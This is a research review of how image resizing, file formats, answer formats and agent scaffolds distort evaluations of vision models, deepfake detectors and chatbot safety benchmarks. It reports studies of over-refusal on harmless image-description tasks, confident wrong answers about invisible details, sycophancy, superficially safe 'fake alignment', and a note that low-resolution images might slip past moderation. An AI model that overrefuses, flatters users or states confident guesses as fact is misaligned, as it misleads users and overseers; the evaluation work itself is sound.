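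Vohra and Xu tested their seven models on random five-character codes, printed in ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds. The backgrounds ranged from 1,024 by 768 pixels to 8,000 by 6,000. A red ring marked each code, so the model did not have to search for it. They define a model's readable size as the height of capital letters at which it gets half the codes exactly right.

On the smallest background, the readable size was 6 pixels or less for every model, so the 5-pixel letter in the example above is close to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest background and 12.0 pixels tall on the largest. Under the older limit, which Vohra and Xu applied themselves, it needed 21.3 pixels.

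Comparing the two limits tests whether shrinking explains the whole effect. If it does, the readable sizes on the largest background should differ by a factor of 1.74, because the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one. The ratio was 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. On the next-largest background it was about 1.55 for both, so shrinking is a good but incomplete explanation.

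Shrinking an image harms text much more than other content. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 questions about high-resolution images, 200 in each of six areas: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about objects, logical reasoning, mathematics and reading text. They made 12 versions of every image, measuring between 112 and 1,344 pixels on the longer side. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 and fitted a straight line to the accuracy in each area. From the smallest images to the largest, the line rises by 46 percentage points for reading text, but by only 2 for coarse perception, which covers questions about the scene as a whole.

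A safety test that depends on recognising the general content of a picture, such as a fight, might therefore still work when the image is heavily shrunk, but one that depends on reading the small print of a medicine label probably would not. This is an inference from accuracy, because Res-Bench doesn't measure harmful replies. Li and colleagues warn that people might use low-resolution images to get past automated moderation, but did not test any moderation system.

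They also wanted to know how stable each model was as the images grew. Their absolute continuous error adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

$$ACE = \sum_{i=1}^{11} |Acc_{i+1} - Acc_i|$$

where $Acc_i$ is the accuracy at size $i$. Dividing by the model's average accuracy gives the relative continuous error, which makes strong and weak models easier to compare. Li and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation between size and accuracy, which is 1 when larger images always give higher accuracy. They conclude that current models pervasively lack robustness to resolution.

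The error measures do not quite support this, because they count steady improvement as instability. The figures mostly show that models are more accurate when more detail is visible. MiniCPM-o-2.6 has a rank correlation of 1, and its absolute continuous error of 22.2 points is exactly its rise in accuracy, from 36.3% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest error, 29.9 points, but 23.7 of those points are the net gain from the smallest images to the largest. Only the other 6.2 come from accuracy falling and recovering, and with 1,200 questions some of that is probably chance.

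### When only the layout changes

Resizing an image also moves the edges of patches and tiles relative to its contents, which can change an answer even if no detail is lost. Padding is a simple way to see this effect because it adds only blank pixels. Li and colleagues measured accuracy of 53.2% on 448-pixel images, 55.3% when they padded the images to 896 pixels, and 52.5% when they padded them to 1,344 pixels. These differences are small, and chance may account for part of them.

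Lin and colleagues designed a better test. Many models switch abruptly from one layout to another as an image grows, so that one extra row of pixels can turn two tiles into four. Lin and colleagues made pairs of images that differed by a single pixel in height or width. In a crossing pair, that pixel switched the layout. In a control pair, made from the same picture at a nearby size, it did not. For each kind of pair they calculated the correctness-flip rate ($CFR$), the share of pairs in which the model answered one image correctly and the other incorrectly, and took the difference:

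$$\Delta = CFR_{cross} - CFR_{control}$$

Across seven models and four sets of questions, $\Delta$ averaged 5.59 percentage points. It was highest for questions about documents (7.3 points) and lowest for general questions about photographs (3.8). It was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 19 of them. The intervals were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

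The two images in a crossing pair still differ in their pixels as well as their layout. To separate these effects, Lin and colleagues ran the same image under both layouts and, separately, both images under the same layout. In all four model families they tested this way, changing the layout flipped more answers than changing the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points. This establishes that layout has an effect of its own. It doesn't show that layout matters more than lost detail when a product shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width, because a one-pixel change removes almost no information.

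Among 300 wrong answers that became correct when only the layout changed, the model could still read the relevant text under the bad layout in 59.3% of cases when told what to read. In one example, a picture shows the number 24 below the name "LOPEZ". Taking one pixel off the image's height reduced the tiles from four to two, and MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its answer from 24 to 1. When directed to the right place, it read "24" from the same two tiles.

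Lin and colleagues blocked one model, LLaVA-NeXT, from accessing the part of the image that contained the answer. After subtracting the effect of blocking an unrelated part, this changed the model's answer in 82.1% of cases under the good layout but only 38.5% under the bad one. The model apparently used the right part of the image less when it answered incorrectly. When the researchers told it what to read, blocking had about the same effect under both layouts (71.8% and 74.4%).

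When the text was still readable, asking models to check their answers corrected only 18.5% of their errors. More explicit help raised this to 97.2%, but some of that help relied on human annotations and known correct values, so a product could not use it to fix these errors.

*ResVision* (The AllSpark Team, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model's image tokens contain and what the model can use. A simple classifier trained on the tokens correctly counted the objects in every test strip, but the model itself never counted correctly when there was more than one object per token.

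As with corrupted images, average scores can hide these effects. Giving both images in a pair the same layout reduced the flip rate by 3 to 9 points in the four families, but changed accuracy by at most about 3 points. If refusals behave the same way, a model could refuse a request in an image 1,000 pixels wide and comply when the image is 1,001 pixels wide, with almost no change in its overall refusal rate. An evaluator could check for this by testing each image at a few neighbouring sizes.

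Lost detail and layout both seem to matter on real photographs. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, sending either the whole photograph or an overview with up to nine tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Claude received 304 of the whole photographs at full size, but tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. On the other 297 photographs, which Claude shrank, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet.

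### Answers about details that are gone

How a model responds when it cannot see a detail is more relevant to safety than its accuracy alone. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, probably because the whole photograph had lost the detail. Two Claude and two Gemini models said they could not tell in about half of these cases. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43% and 48% of all these cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the Claude models.

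Every question let the model answer that the image did not show enough detail. Users rarely offer that option, so confident guesses may be more common in real use. However, models rarely claimed to have read printed codes when the text was far too small, and Vohra and Xu suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because they always contain a plausible answer. A confident misreading of a dose would be a safety failure, but the study had no medical images, so how often that happens is unknown.

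### Refusals when an image changes slightly

The most direct evidence on safety behaviour comes from *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025). The study put harmful instructions, such as "How to make a bomb?", into images as plain black text and asked 18 models to "Describe the image." For comparison, it replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones ("How to make a cake?"). Each set has 1,200 instructions, and each instruction appears in an original image and five altered ones.

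Ren and colleagues count a flat refusal to describe a picture as over-refusal, because describing a picture is a harmless task. They consider the best reply a "safe completion", which describes the image and warns about its content. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the unaltered harmful images and 0.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the harmful images and none of the harmless ones.

Ren and colleagues tested five changes: a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, a smaller font and translation into Chinese. Their main results include neither cropping nor resizing, although they give mild cropping, resizing and rotation as examples of changes that preserve an image's meaning. Most of the changes they tested raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 points. The noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. Rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini varied by more than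 25 points across the changes, while those for the Gemini and GPT-5 families changed by less than 5 points on average.

Using a smaller font comes closest to shrinking the image, because each letter covers fewer pixels. In a preliminary comparison of five models, the smaller font barely changed four models' scores on harmful images. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score (apparently the share of direct answers) fell from 0.70 to 0.34 on harmful images and from 0.92 to 0.72 on harmless ones. The fall on harmless images suggests that caution is not the whole explanation, and the model may have had trouble reading the text. Ren and colleagues used separate text-recognition software to check that the text was legible, but that doesn't establish that every model could read it.

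The refusal rate is also hard to interpret because it includes safe completions, an overlap that Ren and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5-Nano had a refusal rate of 14.5% and a safe completion rate of 12.9%, so nearly all of its "refusals" were the kind of reply the researchers recommend. A higher refusal rate after a change to the image could therefore mean more needless refusals or more good warnings. The study is decent evidence that superficial features of an image can affect whether a model refuses, but it doesn't show how much resizing matters. Measuring that would require testing the same harmful images at several sizes.

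### Matching the test to the product

To match a product that shrinks uploads, an evaluator has to shrink the test images by the same rule. Testing an open model on full-size images would overstate how well it reads small print in such a product, and shrinking them to a round number such as 1,000 pixels may produce a different layout. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the size to which Claude resizes an image, and recommends that developers who need exact coordinates resize images themselves so that their copy matches Claude's. An evaluator can use the same code to resize test images.

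Testing on shrunken images is much less realistic for a product that keeps images at full size. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends full detail for handwriting, small labels and dense tables, because small fields tend to degrade first. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% at low detail and 79.0% at the automatic setting on difficult questions presented as images. The test comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to models, so it deserves less weight than an independent one.

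Some products also let the model zoom in. Vohra and Xu had models name the region they needed and then sent them that region at full resolution, which raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 68.1% to 83.0%. A test that sends one shrunken image would understate what such a product can do.

Testing a model on shrunken images can understate some harms and overstate others. Suppose a product keeps images at full size and its model reads the small print in 90% of them, but a test shrinks the images and the same model reads only 40%. If the model repeats a private address in 10% of the cases where it can read one, it reveals an address in 9% of images in the product and 4% in the test, so the test understates this harm by 5 percentage points. If the model also gives unsafe advice whenever it fails to read a warning label, it does so for 10% of images in the product and 60% in the test, so the test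 overstates this harm by 50 points. Both differences are processing gaps, with opposite signs. The example assumes that image size affects only whether the model can read the text, but the results from Lin and colleagues suggest that size also affects whether the model uses what it can read.

All eight models in Res-Bench were more accurate at the largest image size than at the smallest, although a model can still get an individual question right at the small size and wrong at the large one. A test on smaller images than the product uses can therefore give a plausible upper bound on how often harm comes from the model missing something, provided the test images are otherwise like those of users. It gives no upper bound for harms that require the model to read something first. A harmful reply to a shrunken image still shows that the failure exists if the product can send the model an image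 of that size and layout.

Rankings of models can change with image size. In Res-Bench, GPT-4o beat Qwen2.5-VL by 42.3% to 36.2% when images were 112 pixels wide or tall, but lost by 56.7% to 59.9% on the same questions at 1,344 pixels. In the tests by Vohra and Xu, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on whole photographs (72.4% to 50.7%), but the two were level with tiles (83.5% and 83.7%). Most of the gap on whole photographs came from OpenAI's default setting, which rejected 215 of the 601 photographs. Vohra and Xu counted each rejection as a wrong answer, which is fair for a user who needs an answer. In a test for harmful replies, an evaluator might count the same error messages as safe behaviour, which would make Sol look safer than it is.

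None of these tests measures how often models fail in ordinary use. Vohra and Xu chose questions about small details in large photographs, and Li and colleagues discarded questions that two models could both answer without the image, so image size probably matters more in both question sets than in ordinary use.

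## Detectors of AI-generated images tested on tidy files

In the image tests described so far, evaluators processed the pictures in the same way whatever the correct answer was. A test can also go wrong when the processing differs depending on the correct answer. This has happened often in tests of detectors, programs that decide whether a picture comes from a camera or an AI image generator. Newsrooms and social networks want detectors to catch faked news photographs, so missing a fake and flagging a real photograph as fake both do harm.

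A test set might contain 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 generated pictures. The photographs are JPEG files of many shapes and sizes from the web, and the generated pictures are square PNG files straight from the generator. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves faint traces, while PNG keeps every pixel exactly. A detector trained on such files can learn the rule "JPEG traces mean real" and score 100% without being able to recognise a generated picture at all.

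The detector's accuracy on this test is $(d + r)/2$, where $d$ is the share of generated pictures it flags and $r$ is the share of real ones it does not flag. Once somebody saves the generated pictures as JPEGs too, the rule labels all 2,000 as real. Then $d$ falls from 1 to 0, $r$ stays at 1, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Saving the photographs as PNGs would not remove the clue, because the JPEG traces remain in the pixels.

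Detectors can also use an image's original size to tell photographs from generated pictures. Many detectors first resize every picture to the same small square, but a large photograph shrinks more than a small generated picture, and the shrinking leaves traces. In both cases the test lacks construct validity, because a high score may only show that the detector recognises file formats or sizes.

### "Fake or JPEG?"

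In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found the mismatch between JPEG and PNG in all six detection datasets they examined. They ran their experiments on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The generated pictures are squares between 128 and 1,024 pixels wide. They trained a separate ResNet-50 detector for each generator, then tested each one on pictures from all eight.

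Compressing the generated test pictures at quality 95 out of 100, a light setting, lowered the detectors' average accuracy to 53.9%. Nearly all the new errors were generated pictures labelled as real. The detectors might have learned to recognise JPEG files, but compression might also have erased the traces that generators leave. To separate these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces. The detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression itself therefore pushed the detector towards "real", but the detector did not rely on compression alone, or it would have labelled all the uncompressed photographs as generated.

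The researchers then equalised the training data, first by keeping only photographs compressed at quality 96 and compressing the same number of generated pictures at that setting. Detectors trained on these files reached 67.2% on test pictures compressed at quality 95, up from 53.9%. At quality 60 they reached only 55.1%, up from 50.6%, which suggests that heavy compression also destroys genuine evidence.

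For the three generators that produce 512-pixel squares, the researchers also kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000, yet average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. A second type of network improved by about as much. However, accuracy fell by around 7 points when detectors trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion were tested on pictures from Wukong, which are the same size. That shared size had apparently contributed to the earlier score.

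Matching the file formats and sizes of real and generated pictures can leave or create other differences between them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which the real pictures were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Saving everything as JPEG again would leave the generated pictures with two aligned grids of blocks, while the real ones would have lost their original grid. A detector could then learn to treat an aligned double grid as a sign that a picture was generated. *AIGI-26* (2026) gives real and generated pictures the same sizes and JPEG settings, but it fills the sides of real photographs with blurred mirror images to fit its widest format. This filling could become a new clue if the generated pictures lack it.

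Mismatched files also distort scores for detectors that never trained on them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one such detector seemed to improve when all the pictures in GenImage were heavily compressed. The improvement was partly an artefact, because the real pictures were already JPEGs and initially lost less from further compression than the generated ones. Correcting the mismatch did not change the detectors' ranking.

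### Material that people had already shared

The opposite approach is to collect what people come across online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took most of its material from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked suspicious media for journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public. It also includes posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

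Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals, consulting fact-checks and looking for visible signs of AI, and they dropped any item they could not classify. A second check of about a tenth of the items found disagreement about whether an item was real or fake in at most 2.1% of those checked.

The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The columns for open detectors show averages across three publicly available detectors per medium.

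| Medium | Open detectors on their original tests | Open detectors on circulated material | Leading commercial detector on circulated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report these falls as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their figures for video give about 41%. The percentages understate the loss of performance, because a detector whose AUC falls by half from a perfect 1 does no better than chance. A detector can also have an accuracy above 50% and still barely separate real images from fakes. One open image detector had an accuracy of 63%, but it labelled 99% of the real images as fake, along with 99.9% of the fakes. About 61% of the images were fake, so labelling every image as fake would have been about 61% accurate.

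The commercial detectors did much better, with accuracy of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. There are no earlier scores for these products, so we can't tell how far their accuracy fell. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers called some hard-to-trace clips fake only if at least two commercial detectors did so.

### Newer generators or rougher files

Compression and re-sharing explain only part of the fall, because the material that circulated in 2024 also came from newer generators than the older tests covered. The study contains evidence that the newer generators mattered. Two open video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. Retraining on part of the collection shrank this difference to about 5%. Retraining also raised the AUC of the best open audio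 detector from 0.58 to 0.92, but the retraining data contained both the new generators' output and the rough files, so the recovery doesn't separate the two causes.

Separating them requires varying the generator and the processing independently. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) trained detectors on clean files from two generators, StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL, then tested the detectors on pictures from eight generators, before and after the pictures were uploaded to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded again. StyleGAN2 and its successor StyleGAN3 are convenient to compare because both generate faces. The table shows the percentage of generated faces that five of the detectors caught.

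| Detector | StyleGAN2, clean | StyleGAN2, via Facebook | StyleGAN3, clean | StyleGAN3, via Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P2G | 93 | 2 | 82 | 1 |
| R50-ND | 100 | 85 | 0 | 46 |
| MISLNet | 100 | 72 | 0 | 78 |
| CLIP-D | 94 | 80 | 96 | 96 |

P2G performed fairly well on images from the new generator but not on images shared on Facebook, and the reverse was true of R50-ND. Testing only on circulated images would have hidden this difference, because both detectors would have performed poorly. To improve, P2G would need compressed images added to its training data, and R50-ND would need images from more generators.

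R50-ND's results also show that how much of a drop is attributed to the new generator, and how much to the processing, can depend on which the evaluator changes first. Its score fell by 54 points between clean StyleGAN2 faces and shared StyleGAN3 faces. Changing the generator first lowers the score by 100 points, and sharing on Facebook then raises it by 46. Changing the processing first lowers it by 15 points, and the new generator lowers it by another 39. MISLNet's apparent recovery on shared StyleGAN3 faces is less impressive because it was labelling far more images as fake, whether they were real or not. The share of real faces it labelled correctly fell from 99% to 41% on Facebook.

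X is a useful control because it leaves pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. NPR caught 43% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures, which are 512 pixels wide, both before and after they were shared on X, but only 8% after they were shared on Facebook. This is good evidence that Facebook's processing caused the drop, rather than something peculiar about the pictures chosen for sharing.

Newer generators also vary in how hard they are to detect. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) used AIGI-Now, a benchmark with one part in matched file formats and another made up of heavily degraded pictures. On the matched files, the NPR detector was 96.6% accurate for pictures from GPT-4o but only 50.2% accurate for those from FLUX-pro. On the degraded pictures, its accuracy was about 50% for both.

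### Sharing, scanning and photographing the same pictures

A paired test can also cover rougher treatment than a single upload. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, passed 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures through messaging and social platforms two to six times each. They also scanned or photographed printouts of the pictures and photographed them on screens and as projections. They tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models, after training most of the detectors further on part of the collection.

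After re-sharing, 14 of the 17 detectors caught a smaller percentage of the generated pictures. SAFE's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 0.9%, while its accuracy on real pictures rose from 88.2% to 98.9%, because it now labelled almost everything as real. DIRE, which tries to rebuild each picture with a diffusion model, caught about as many generated pictures after re-sharing (90.3%) as before (89.7%), but only 1.4% after printing, scanning or photographing. A detector's success after one kind of processing is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed after another.

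GPT-4o detected 96.3% of the original generated pictures, 79.4% after re-sharing and 69.2% after scanning or photographing. Li and colleagues did not train it for the task, so it presumably had not learned the format shortcut. The drop in its detection rate suggests that re-sharing removes real evidence as well as accidental clues. People also did worse on re-shared pictures. Participants who judged everyday scenes recognised 65% of the original generated pictures and 47% of the re-shared ones.

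Training affects the size of the processing gap. When Zhou and colleagues trained NPR only on GenImage pictures from one generator and tested it on the same collection, it fell from 74.9% to 0.2% after re-sharing. In the earlier study, where NPR had further training on the collection, it fell from 49.2% to 28.1%. A simple classifier built on DINOv3, a large vision model trained on web pictures, fell from 93.0% to 71.2%, much less than NPR did in Zhou and colleagues' test. They think this is because the web already contains many generated pictures. In another test, a version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite photographs caught 12% of the generated pictures, compared with 90% for the web version. As with blurred photographs, such prior exposure still helps people who use the detector.

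### What a detector's score supports

These tests best support claims that a failure exists. SAFE misses re-shared fakes because of processing that happens in ordinary use of popular apps. A high score on mismatched files is much weaker evidence that a detector works, since it could get that score without being able to recognise generated pictures.

Error rates on clean files don't bound the error rates in use. They usually understate how many fakes a detector will miss. The false alarm rate can rise or fall. Re-sharing cut it from 11.8% to 1.2% for SAFE, but Facebook's processing raised it from 1% to 59% for MISLNet on real faces. An evaluator who wants a bound for a platform has to send the test pictures through that platform, and repeat the test when the company changes its processing.

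In the study of training-free detectors, comparisons between detectors still held after GenImage's file formats were corrected, but they often don't hold after images are re-shared. On the originals collected by Li and colleagues, SAFE averaged 93% across real and generated pictures, and another detector, AIDE, averaged 79%. After re-sharing, SAFE fell to 50% and AIDE to 77%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* provides the strongest support for a claim about rates, as long as the claim is about a service like TrueMedia.org in 2024. Its items are close to a sample of what such a service received, except that they leave out items the labellers could not settle and pictures without realistic faces. The same figures would mislead a social network. The commercial image detector in the table caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.1%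 of real images. If only one image in 100 on a network were fake, the detector would flag about 71 fakes and 110 real images in every 10,000, so most of its alarms would be false even if both error rates stayed the same.

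## The same safety questions as multiple choice and as open questions

Evaluators of chatbots also alter inputs, often to make scoring cheaper. They list possible answers under each question and add an answer template (an instruction that fixes the form of the reply, such as "reply with one letter"). A short program can then compare the letter with an answer key. Scoring freely written replies requires people or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. A multiple-choice score is good evidence about how a model behaves in real use only if the model behaves similarly when it writes freely.

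### Two early comparisons

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) put 75 safety questions to 14 models, both as open questions and as multiple choice. The safe option came from a model with good safety training, and the harmful one from a model that had been tricked into misbehaving. Every model answered at least 85% of the open questions safely. On multiple choice, GPT-3.5-Turbo still scored 96%, but Baichuan2-13B fell from 100% to 45% and MOSS from 95% to 11%.

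Wang and colleagues concluded that some models had learned to write safe-sounding replies without learning which replies are safe. To check this, they trained two models on the safe answers. Both models then answered every open question safely, but one model's multiple-choice score rose by only 12 percentage points and the other's fell by 4. The 14 models could handle the multiple-choice format, averaging 76% on multiple-choice science questions and 82% on open versions of the same questions.

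The scoring rule probably exaggerated the gap. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every order of the options. With two options, a model that guesses at random passes about a quarter of the questions, and one that always picks the first letter passes none. MOSS scored below the guessing rate, so it may have favoured a letter rather than the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues describe this rule only for the safety questions, so the science questions may have been an easier test of the same skill.

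Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *SafetyBench*, viewed multiple choice more favourably. They rewrote each of 70 difficult questions from their benchmark in two ways. One original question listed several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave and asked which were safe. The first rewrite kept the list but dropped the lettered answers, as if a user wanted an opinion on some ideas. The second asked only what to do. People judged the replies of six models. On average, the models answered 52% of the original questions correctly and gave safe replies to 57% of the questions with a list and 82% of the fully open ones.

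Both studies found that models did better on open questions, but they differ on whether a multiple-choice score predicts how safely a model answers them. In the SafetyBench comparison, the correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and safe replies to fully open questions was 0.91 across the six models. In *Fake Alignment*, the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.46 across 14 models, partly because the open scores were all so high that they varied little.

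### Adding agent scaffolds

Many products now put an agent scaffold around the model, meaning software that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. A scaffold can change the format of a question before the model receives it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores from direct calls to a model still hold inside three common scaffolds. The study covers February 2026 versions of six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. It uses four safety benchmarks:

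- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages, some of which leave the answer open so that a biased model will fall back on a stereotype.
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice opinion questions in which the user first reveals a view, and a model passes by choosing an answer that does not cater to it.
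- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 requests, 375 of which a model should answer and 125 of which it should refuse.

Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
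- In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras preregistered the main design, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Gringras added the sycophancy test later, because the questions first chosen to measure sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, and kept those original questions as a control. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers from an older Gemini model, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

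Averaged over all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is one extra failure in every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each scored 0.8 points lower, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct calls.

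Larger effects cancel out in these averages. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by about 4 points and lowered the BBQ score by about 8. Its critic looks for bias, among other faults, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ passages that contain the answer. In further tests with a stricter bias reviewer, models more often replied that the answer was unknown even when the passage gave it, which suggests why accuracy fell. Such replies lower the safety score, though a user might call them unhelpful rather than unsafe.

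### Where the answer options went

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and on BBQ, where the score fell by about 8 points. On XSTest and OR-Bench, which have no answer options, the score rose by about 7 points. Gringras suspected that splitting the task had removed the answer options, and recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs.

Of the 150 original questions, 75 contained option markers such as "(A)". These markers reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. The final call received the whole question again, including any options. Most workers had therefore answered an open question, and for the multiple-choice questions the final call usually had to fit their answers to options the workers had not received. The count could miss some options, because a search for markers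 would not find an option that the model had paraphrased in a sub-question.

In an invented example, a passage describes a nurse and a mechanic who arrive late, and the question is who forgot the keys. The options are the nurse, the mechanic and "not enough information". If a worker receives only "Which of the two is more likely to forget keys?", it will probably guess. The final call then receives that guess and may choose one of the two people, although the passage supports neither.

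Gringras also built a version of map-reduce that added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
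| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Across the five models, it recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The added instruction may also have helped, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the options alone. Workers also lose other context when they receive only a sub-question, which could explain some of the remaining loss.

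Two smaller comparisons support the view that missing content caused much of the decline. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning was not the cause. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under the original map-reduce scaffold but only 4 under the LangChain software library's version, which also gives workers the original question. The factual control is harder to explain this way, because it is also multiple choice and map-reduce barely changed its average score. However, its questions have only two options, and a worker can presumably answer "Does your model use self-attention?" without seeing them.

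The loss of 7.3 points is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it is a poor estimate of what users would experience, because the scaffold removed something that users seldom send. Including a product's scaffold usually makes a test more realistic, but it does not help much if the test items contain features that real inputs lack.

### Opposite movements on sycophancy

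On the sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average pass rate by only 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but it had large and opposite effects on two of the models. Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average alone would wrongly suggest that the scaffold makes no difference to sycophancy in these models.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. About half of those Opus wrote mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases when the sub-questions mentioned it and 46.0% when they didn't. For Llama the figures were 12.4%, which is close to its rate in direct calls, and 35.8%. So Llama may have improved because its workers often weren't given the user's views. This analysis was exploratory, and the models may have tended to include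 the user's views when the original question already invited agreement.

### Changing only the format

The map-reduce result led Gringras to run a separate experiment on format. Five models answered 220 questions from five benchmarks, each as multiple choice and as an open question. The models answered each version once directly and once through a scaffold that gave the whole question to three workers, for a total of 4,400 answers. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it. The scaffold made almost no difference to the combined scores, so the table shows averages of the direct and scaffolded results.

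| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The opposite result on general knowledge is easy to understand, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it. Some questions also make little sense without their options. Gringras found three that referred to the missing list, and leaving them out reduced the difference in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The factual-recall result is inconclusive, because ten questions give an interval from −16 to +15 points.

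On BBQ, the gap was larger than average, at 8.2 points, on the 28 questions whose passages contain the answer, which suggests that open answers don't score well just because models can hedge. For sycophancy, Gringras suggests that a multiple-choice question shows the model the agreeable answer, whereas the model has to come up with its own answer to an open question. Open questions also let the model set out both sides, which it can't do by choosing a single letter.

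On sycophancy, the model that came first depended on the question format. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% on open questions. GPT-5.2's score differed by only 2.9 points between the formats, while Opus's differed by 32.9. With 70 questions, a 15-point lead is about as large as chance could produce, so neither ordering is secure, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in Opus's scores.

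### Different scorers for the two formats

The main limit of the format experiment is that Gringras scored the two versions differently. A program read the multiple-choice letters, and a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap in scores comes from models behaving differently when they write freely and how much comes from the scoring.

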